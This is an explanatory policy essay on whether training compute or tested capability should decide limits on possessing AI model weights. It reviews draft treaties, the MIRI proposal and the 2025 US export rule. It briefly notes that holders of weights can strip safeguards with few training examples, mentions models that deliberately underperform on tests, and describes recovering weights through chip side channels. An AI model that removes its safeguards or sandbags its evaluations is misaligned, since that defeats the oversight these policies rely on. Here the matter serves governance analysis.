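# Training compute or tested capability: what should trigger limits on possessing AI models

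## What a limit on possessing AI models has to measure

A possession limit on AI models is a rule about who may hold a copy of a trained model. Limits on who may train one are better known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that such agreements largely rely on controlling the hardware needed to build advanced models. That leaves open what happens to a model once it exists, whether a company has it on its servers, a foreign government has stolen it, or anyone can download it.

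A limit on possessing AI models needs a trigger, meaning a measurable condition that brings a model under the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and treats whatever exceeds that value more strictly. For a possession limit, the quantity could be either the amount of computation used to train the model or the model's capabilities as measured by tests.

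### The model as a file

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text. It turns the text so far into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out close to random. Developers train the model by showing it trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights a little so that its predictions improve.

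A model's weights hold the result of nearly everything the developer paid for, including the chips, data, electricity and researchers' techniques. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) singles out weights for protection for that reason. It quotes earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, who wrote that in some but not all cases, anyone who gets the weights can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

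Running a copy of an AI model can take far less hardware than training the model did. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and the copy works exactly as well. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of those chips have enough memory to run the finished model, so someone who copies it needs about a thousandth of the hardware Meta used for training, and none of the data.

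A person who has the model file can also do more with it than one who uses the model through a website. *Structured access* (2022) notes that someone with a local copy can retrain the model for a new task or remove the developer's safety features from the code. A user who only sends prompts can sometimes trick a model into misbehaving for a while, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that someone with the weights can strip the safeguards with relatively few training examples, keep the full capabilities, and pass the altered model on to others.

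Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights closed, so new holders can get them only through theft or leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

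A possession limit therefore differs from a training limit in how easily violations can be detected and in what it covers. A large training run happens in a particular place over weeks or months. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips' worth, and may miss smaller ones. A run of Llama's size exceeds that threshold. A model stored on a disk in a drawer gives off no signal, and sixteen chips in an office basement give off very little. A training limit also doesn't cover models that already exist, whereas a person can break a possession limit without having trained anything.

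### Counting the arithmetic of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's rating to the car's speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an older Nvidia chip, the A100, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

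Nobody has to watch the chips to get a decent estimate, because a short formula does it:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calls this formula the standard approximation and uses it to compare more than a dozen models.

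For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The hardware figures allow a rough check. Meta reports that 16,384 chips each sustained about 400 trillion operations a second during the main phase of training, and at that rate the full total would take about 67 days. An inspector could compare that estimate with the data centre's logs.

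Meta's researchers also set the compute budget before they trained the model. They then used scaling laws (curves fitted to many small training runs) to decide how to divide it between model size and training data. From the curves, they estimated that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens would be best, and Meta settled on something close to that. Heim and Koessler count the ability to estimate compute before training among the main advantages of using it in regulation, since a developer planning a run this expensive has to know roughly how big it will be.

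The estimate is harder to rely on when it falls near a threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the current open-weight flagship of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, in this case 49 billion parameters, and by convention the formula counts only those. Wrongly counting all 1.6 trillion would give a figure over thirty times higher. With 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 percent below the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. The formula isn't accurate to 3 percent. It also covers only pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and leaves out post-training, in which the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, reason or write code.

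Whether to count post-training compute is disputed. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because it usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute total (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model) and because many different people may repeat it on the same model. But they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so a small addition to the total can accompany a large change in what the model can do.

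Heim and Koessler describe an indirect relationship between training compute and risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still support using it as a first filter.

### Testing what a model can do

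The alternative to measuring training compute is to test for dangerous abilities directly. A capability evaluation has four parts. If the worry is that a model can break into computer networks, the testers first need tasks, say forty practice networks with known weaknesses. They then need a harness, the software that gives the model a command line, a memory of what it has tried, and a number of attempts. They also need a scoring rule, such as whether the model retrieved a hidden file, and a pass mark, the share of networks above which the model counts as dangerous.

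The pass mark is the part of a test that depends most openly on judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests one way to set it, which is to find out what attackers can already do and put the mark above that. The paper also says experts must agree on the mark while designing the test. This is much better than arguing about it afterwards, when a particular company's model is being judged.

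A model's test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more running time or add a little extra training. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends tools and extra training as good practice, along with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and a way to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

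A model's measured capability can depend on how its training is finished and how it is tested. When Meta finished training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on practice problems from a set of school mathematics questions, its score on that set rose by 24 percent. The same treatment did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek found that the smaller of its two V4 models matches the larger on reasoning tasks if it gets more time to think. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts that, on some tasks that involve acting over many steps, the evaluation group METR found larger differences between ways of eliciting a model than between successive versions of it. The paper concludes that a claim about capability with no account of the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

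A good score is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a bad one. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, unless the solution was in its training data, but a failure may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), also complicates both measures. DeepSeek built V4 partly this way. It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then had a single student learn from all of them. When the formula is applied to a student, it leaves out the operations used to train the teacher.

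### What the file reveals to its holder

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Whoever trained the model knows this amount, often before training starts. Capability is what the model can do now, and finding that out requires testing.

Training compute is a convenient measure for a rule on training, because the developer has to follow the rule and knows the figure. A possession limit applies to whoever holds the model file, who may not be the developer. Training compute is estimated from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The holder can count the parameters in the file, but the number of tokens isn't recorded there, and only the developer is sure to have it. Two of the models in *ÜberWeb* have 3 billion parameters each, so their weights take up about the same space on a disk, but one was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 9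 trillion. Their training compute therefore differs by a factor of nine.

As a model changes hands, the record of its training compute tends to get lost and its test results tend to go out of date. Suppose a company trains a model and publishes the weights. A second company trains it a bit further and renames it. A hobbyist then compresses it to run on cheaper chips and posts it on a file-sharing site, and an inspector finds it on someone else's server. The first company knows how much compute it used and the second knows how much it added, but the server's owner may know only the name on the download page. Any of them could test the file, given chips and skill, but the first company's old results no longer describe it, because the second company changed the model.

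This helps explain why informed people disagree about which measure outsiders can check more easily. Heim and Koessler count external verification as a strength of compute, because the firm that rents out the chips can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model. The *California Report* rates evaluation results as easier to reproduce from outside, since checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Heim and Koessler's claim fits a training run in progress at a cooperative data centre, while the *California Report*'s fits a model file that somebody already has. Even for training runs, the compute check is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm the compute figures that developers report.

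The *California Report* mentions a limit on lead in toys, which is a useful comparison. American law allows at most 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products, and a laboratory can check this by testing the toy, without the factory's records. But chemists agree on how to measure lead, whereas the capabilities a test finds in an AI model can depend on the tester's skill.

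### Misses and false alarms

Any trigger will miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms by covering some harmless ones. A compute threshold misses a dangerous model trained with little compute and raises a false alarm over a harmless one trained with a lot. A capability threshold misses a dangerous model when testers fail to bring out what it can do. It raises a false alarm when the test is easier than the real crime, or when the answers were in the model's training data.

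Lowering the threshold for a limit catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) recommends balancing the two error rates according to how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose five of a hundred models are dangerous. A low threshold catches all five and thirty harmless models, while a high threshold catches three of the five and two harmless models. The low threshold catches two more dangerous models and twenty-eight more harmless ones, so it is the better choice if missing a dangerous model does more than fourteen times as much harm as catching a harmless one.

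That condition is easy to meet under a reporting duty. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights and share safety test results. A false alarm means some paperwork for a well-funded company, and the government can stop asking for reports if the model proves harmless.

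Mistakes do much more harm under a ban on possession than under a reporting requirement. A false alarm takes a useful model away from everyone who has it. For an open-weight model, that could mean thousands of companies and laboratories that had no part in training it and no way to know how much compute it took. A miss is also more serious, because a ban is meant to prevent the harm and a report is meant only to warn of it. It isn't obvious whether a ban adds more to the harm from false alarms or to the harm from misses.

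Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with light, provisional requirements and using better measures for burdensome or final ones. They also recommend that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement have a higher threshold, so that it covers fewer models. This second recommendation is harder to follow for possession than for reporting. A regulator that sets a reporting threshold too high can lower it the next year and collect the reports it missed. If a possession threshold is too high, people will have lawfully copied the model file in the meantime, and lowering the threshold won't recover those copies.

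## Two draft treaties that draw the line in training compute

Two published draft treaties use the same compute threshold but differ on possession. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes banning possession of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning new training above 10^24 FLOP but letting people keep and run existing models. The second draft comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. No government has adopted either draft.

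### A ban on holding models

Article II of Miotti's draft requires each state to ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both military and civilian purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safety rules, such as information security requirements, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Miotti treats training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

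The five verbs cover different people. "Development" covers the company that trains the model, "transfer" covers someone who posts the weights online, and "possession" covers someone who downloaded them and never ran them. The ban would have applied at once to models already in service. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft names OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to shut it down and give up the weights. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 38 times the compute limit, and anyone with a copy in a state that had joined would have been breaking the law.

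The lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP, is very low. A single H100 would reach it in about a month at the speed Meta's chips sustained when training Llama. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, takes 18 times as much compute. The rules cover using models as well as developing them, so a small business running that model would also have to show compliance.

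The rest of the draft does little to enforce the possession ban. Article V requires states to report where they have large concentrations of chips and to allow checks that nobody is using them to develop a model above the line. But the draft doesn't require anyone to declare which model weights they hold, and it sets out no procedure for destroying them. Article IV requires emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but its example is withdrawing access through an API, which customers use to send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This works as long as nobody else has a copy. Miotti took some of his principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possession but enforces its ban through declarations, inspections and supervised destruction.

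Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, and Article III has the states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Lowering a training threshold affects only later training runs, but lowering a possession threshold also affects models that people have already obtained legally. If a university downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the states then lower the possession threshold to 3 × 10^23, the university will be holding a banned model. Articles II and III include no grace period, and the university may not find out that its model is banned, because the weights contain no record of how much compute was used to train them.

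Miotti's draft also has a capability threshold. Article II bans the "development and use" of human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, however little compute went into them, but gives no test for deciding which systems those are. The ban also leaves out possession, so a person could legally keep a highly dangerous model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP as long as nobody ran it. Article XI lets individual states go further and regulate by benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

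Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition would leave out most of the compute it is meant to count. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting all operations in the format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### A ban on training that spares existing models

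MIRI published its draft in November 2025 as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first report it and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It uses "post-training" more broadly than usual, to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

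The third threshold is MIRI's substitute for a possession ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They think it's infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily.

The wide range of that estimate is itself a problem for a possession ban. Scher and colleagues had confident compute figures for only some well-known models, because many developers don't publish the data. A government that banned possession of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would need a list of them, and for dozens of models it might not know whether they belonged on the list.

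The MIRI team defends a ceiling below what some developers have already reached by citing arms treaties that also set limits below existing levels. One of them, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, named the warships to be scrapped, according to a note to an earlier version of MIRI's *Article IV*. The MIRI draft sets a similarly low ceiling but doesn't require developers to destroy models already above it. That omission makes sense because rivals could watch a battleship being broken up, while a developer could delete a model and secretly keep a copy.

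How much would the post-training limit prevent? Applying the standard formula to Llama 3.1 405B gives the amount of extra text a holder could train it on:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10 tokens

The limit of 10^23 FLOP allows further training on 41 billion tokens, which takes about 0.3 percent of the compute Meta originally used. Since post-training usually adds about 1 percent, the limit allows roughly a quarter of a normal round of post-training for a model this size. It is much looser for small models. The holder of a model with 8 billion parameters could train it on about 2 trillion more tokens.

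The limit does not stop someone from removing a model's safeguards, because doing so takes relatively few examples. Training Llama on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 1/800 of the level at which anyone has to report a run, and the ban starts at a higher level still.

The draft's hardware rule also allows people to keep running old models. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in monitored facilities, but smaller ones can stay in private hands. Sixteen H100s are enough to run a large existing model such as Llama. The MIRI team calculates that training on them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be impractical for a private owner to train a banned model in secret.

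These gaps exist because the agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence. It rests on the view that existing models couldn't cause the kind of catastrophe that superintelligence could. A government more worried about criminals using today's models to attack computer networks would get little from this draft.

### How far apart the proposed thresholds are

Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and list the thresholds they set. Four of the proposals concentrate on ways to verify an agreement and set no threshold. The other four are the MIRI draft and three texts from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path*. *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author is also Miotti, is separate from his 2023 treaty and sets much higher thresholds. The figures in the table's last three rows come from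 the survey.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Rule on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP (also bans possession) | 10^21 FLOP | No separate limit |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No separate limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
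| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No separate limit |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and Miotti's name is on both proposals. Training Llama 3.1 405B from scratch would break the rules in the first three rows and require a licence under the last two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, used almost ten times the threshold of the two strictest bans but falls just under 10^25, the lowest limit in each of the last three rows. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

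Unlike the other rules, the post-training rule in *A Narrow Path* requires a licence when a modification makes a model more capable, regardless of how much compute the modification uses. In principle, that would include a change that uses little compute but has a large effect, which MIRI's limit would not cover. But the rule depends on capability evaluations, because someone has to measure the model before and after the change.

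All of these numbers are judgment calls rather than measurements of where danger begins. The MIRI team chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They expected models trained with less compute than that to be safe, and they wanted some margin for better training methods. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft describes its figures as "best-guess numbers", kept in to make the text feel more concrete.

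The three thresholds, which are guesses, are the same in Article IV of the book's draft, the November 2025 text and MIRI's later summary, but the approval process changed between the two drafts. Under the book's draft, a developer could go ahead if the international agency hadn't answered within 30 days. The November text requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and allows only training techniques on an approved list.

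A version of the MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Scher and colleagues still claim in the abstract that the plan would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today". If the thresholds stay the same, that claim is harder to make than it was in November 2025, because the team assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft does allow the thresholds to be lowered. The agency's director can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

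### Why the MIRI team chose compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. They settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. This is a good reason to use compute in a limit on training, because when an inspector has to decide whether a run may start, there is no model to test.

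That reason doesn't apply to possession, because a model that someone possesses already exists, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can test it. A possession limit based on compute therefore needs a different justification, and at least two are worth considering.

A model's training compute stays fixed as long as nobody trains it further, while its measured capability can rise. The MIRI team raises the possibility that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test. Under a capability threshold, a hospital might check its model, find it legal, and be in breach a year later because a researcher elsewhere had found a better prompt. Under a compute threshold, the hospital would be in breach only if the government lowered the threshold. But if the new prompt does make the model dangerous, the compute threshold still won't cover it.

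The other justification is speed. Good tests take time, and a developer can publish the weights as soon as training ends. A compute threshold can apply from that moment, so a government could require developers to keep any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on secure servers until testers have finished. I find this justification more convincing than the first, but it supports a temporary hold on new models, not a permanent ban on possessing them.

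A permanent ban would produce many false alarms. The MIRI team considered the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 safe enough for people to keep using. If they were right, Miotti's possession ban would have covered all of those models even though none was catastrophically dangerous.

### Capability tests inside the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets all its thresholds in FLOP, but it also refers to capability in several places. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so under the draft the parties presume that a developer who breaks the compute limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

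Article IV also lets the international agency pause training. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the agency can ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase also used in the book's version of Article IV, the agency can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe. Neither version defines "worrisome" or sets a pass mark. This lets the agency respond to something nobody expected, but it also makes a dispute likely each time, because the developer of a paused model has no agreed standard to check the decision against.

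Article IV also lets the agency approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. A limit based on compute alone would treat a large medical model and a large general-purpose model alike, so the exemption reduces the number of safe models that are blocked.

Under Article XIII, the agency may test models trained legally under the agreement, using methods it chooses. MIRI says the purpose is to update the training thresholds. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP turned out to be surprisingly good at AI research, the agency could propose lowering the ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower threshold would restrict later training, but the model that prompted the change would already exist. Articles IV and XIII give the agency no explicit power to order the deletion of a finished model.

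### Proving that a model is gone

An order to delete a model would be hard to verify in any case. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should stop catastrophically dangerous models before anyone trains them, because they may be too difficult to contain afterwards. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build another model that would, or be modified to do either. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft with three others, so his paper is a fuller defence of its approach, not an independent check on it.

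He begins by pointing out that a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than the 10,000 or 100,000 that may be used to train it. Governments trying to contain a dangerous model would therefore have to find and monitor small clusters that a limit on training need not cover. They would probably have to drop the MIRI draft's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s.

The second difficulty is verifying deletion. Suppose an American company agrees to destroy a dangerous model it has trained, and China wants proof. Chinese inspectors can watch the company wipe its disks, but this shows only that those disks were wiped. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so another copy could be almost anywhere. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread instances of the model across different chips and save checkpoints as they go. The MIRI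 draft would create more copies by letting the international agency request checkpoints.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and thinks it might remain one even if the company kept a tamper-proof log of every copy from the first day of training. An attacker can sometimes recover weights from physical signals that a chip gives off while it runs, such as changes in its power use, and the log wouldn't record a copy made that way. This would be easier for the company than for an outside spy because the company controls the hardware.

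As a fallback, Barnett proposes monitoring the chips that could run the model. Inspectors would either look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. They would also watch the developer for signs of weights leaving the building, though a copy might have left before they arrived. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm this. If the developer had published them, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

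This is a strong argument against relying on a possession ban to reassure a rival, because one hidden copy is enough to defeat the ban. It is weaker against a ban with a more modest aim. Barnett accepts that the measures he recommends are less useful to governments willing to settle for much less certainty. A possession ban could still make companies stop selling access to a model and make websites take down the weights. Inspectors can also find the large data centres needed to serve millions of users. The ban would therefore remove much of any danger from large numbers of casual users, but it would achieve very little against one government running a few hidden chips.

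Proving deletion is equally hard whether the trigger is compute or capability, since in both cases inspectors are looking for copies of a file. But a government can enforce a compute threshold before the weights exist, whereas a test can reveal a dangerous capability only once they do. Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason to use compute in a limit on training, but compute no longer has this advantage for a model that people already have.

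## The 2025 United States export control on model weights

In January 2025 the United States government adopted a rule that used training compute to decide who abroad could receive a model's weights. It was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited exports of AI chips. The framework was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls. According to *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before anyone had to comply with it. But the rule settled questions that the draft treaties skip, such as how to count training compute for a model trained on another model's outputs.

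### Who could receive the weights

The control, classified as 4E091, applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, about 2.6 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone sending such weights to another country, or transferring them within one, needed a licence. The bureau's decision depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. It would normally approve companies from 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and normally refuse everyone else. A Brazilian bank could expect a refusal even if it wanted the weights for its London office.

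The Bureau of Industry and Security refused licenses by default because a single leak of the weights could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. The bureau put no new limits on using a model through an API, so the Brazilian bank could still have sent prompts to the developer's servers.

Companies from the 18 partners did not need a licence if they stored the weights in a facility that met the rule's security requirements, which had a deadline of January 15, 2026. The facility could be in a third country, so a Japanese company could have kept the weights in a data centre in Brazil, but not in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. A separate approval scheme for large data-centre operators required them to have a credible plan or track record on physical, cyber and personnel security, and no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies.

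The bureau also claimed authority over models trained abroad if the developer used chips subject to US export controls. A French company that trained a model above the threshold on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil.

An export control avoids part of the record-keeping problem that a general possession ban would have, because the person who needs the licence is often the developer, who knows how much compute the training took. The bureau also told cloud companies to be suspicious when a customer with a parent company outside the partner countries asked for help training a model above the threshold, and to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

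### What counted towards the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 for two reasons. Models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, those at 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

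The rule's technical notes use the standard formula of 6 × N × D, but the bureau wanted developers to count the compute from every stage of training, including the fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler would leave out. Developers didn't have to count the compute used to collect and clean the data.

Distillation got a rule of its own. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that went into generating the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. With several unpublished teachers that each passed the 10 percent mark, only the one with the most training compute counted. (The EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.)

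Suppose a company trains a student model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a third of them on text from a private teacher model. Training the teacher took 8 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took another 10^24.

4 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^25 = 1.21 × 10^26

The student is above the threshold, although its own training used far less compute than that. If the teacher's weights had been public, the total would have been 4.1 × 10^25, and the company could have sent the student anywhere without a licence under this control. Counting the teacher's compute is a sensible way to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by using most of their compute to train a teacher, but the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. A company that buys a rival's outputs through an API usually can't find out.

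Further training of a closed model added to its total, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after another 10^25. The bureau set a looser limit for open-weight models because it wanted people to be able to adapt them. Anyone could train an open model further and keep the result private without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which doesn't match the regulation.

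Even the lower figure is 200 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans post-training. The allowance would have covered almost everything people ordinarily do to an open model, including changes that make it much more capable.

### A threshold tied to the best open model

The rule exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Among those who benefited, it mentioned independent safety researchers and small companies that had built translation apps on open models. Under the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to email its weights to one Brazilian bank, and would probably not have got it, but could have posted the same weights online for everyone.

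The bureau then added a second exemption for closed models that were no longer ahead of the best open models. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Officials were to identify the most capable open model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt. In effect, the threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and this estimate. The estimate could rise when someone released a better open model, but the bureau specified that it shouldn't fall as training methods improved.

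In an invented example of how that might have worked, the best open model at first scores 50 on the combined benchmarks, and matching it would take 8 × 10^25 operations. That is below 10^26, so the threshold stays at 10^26 and all four closed models in the table need licences. Then a company releases an open model that scores 70, and officials estimate that matching it would take 4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold rises to that figure.

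| Closed model | Training compute | Benchmark score | Licence needed before the release | Licence needed after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | 58 | Yes | No |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | 75 | Yes | No |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 9 × 10^26 | 85 | Yes | Yes |

The bureau's introduction describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which would exempt A and C and keep B and D under control. The regulation compares training compute instead, so it treats A and D as intended but gets B and C wrong. B is now exempt even though it is better than any public model, because its developer found an efficient way to train it. C still needs a licence even though a better model is free to download.

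Efficient open models make this problem worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, and DeepSeek has published its methods. Even if post-training and the specialist teachers raised that total several-fold, matching the model with published methods would take less than 10^26 operations. Its release would therefore not have changed the threshold, however well it performed. A closed model that an American company had trained less efficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations would have remained subject to the export control even if DeepSeek's model beat it on every benchmark.

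The choice of benchmarks would also have mattered. Open models could have caught up on a combined score while still being well behind at, say, breaking into computer networks. The threshold would then have risen, and the controls would no longer have applied to some closed models that were better than open models at what officials were worried about.

### How long the control would protect a new model

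If the exemption worked as intended, a closed model would stay under export control only until an open model caught up with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put open models about a year behind closed ones in late 2024 and about three months behind on average in late 2025, using different methods for the two estimates.

The difference between those two figures is large for a rule like this. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. If that growth continues, training methods don't change, and the newest closed model was trained with 10^27 operations, a one-year lag would put the threshold at around 2.2 × 10^26. A three-month lag would put it at around 6.9 × 10^26, and only models close to the frontier would need a licence.

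The bureau set chip quotas in the same rule for approved data-centre operators outside the partner countries, aiming to keep each one about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. If open models trail by only three months, a foreign developer could download a rough equivalent of a controlled model long before it had the chips to train one.

A short delay could still have some value. The bureau relied on a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department. In that report, NTIA observed that closed models are currently good indicators of what open models may later be able to do. Officials could spend the three months testing the closed model and warning the people who would have to defend against an open version. They would need early access to the closed model to do this, which an export licence doesn't give them.

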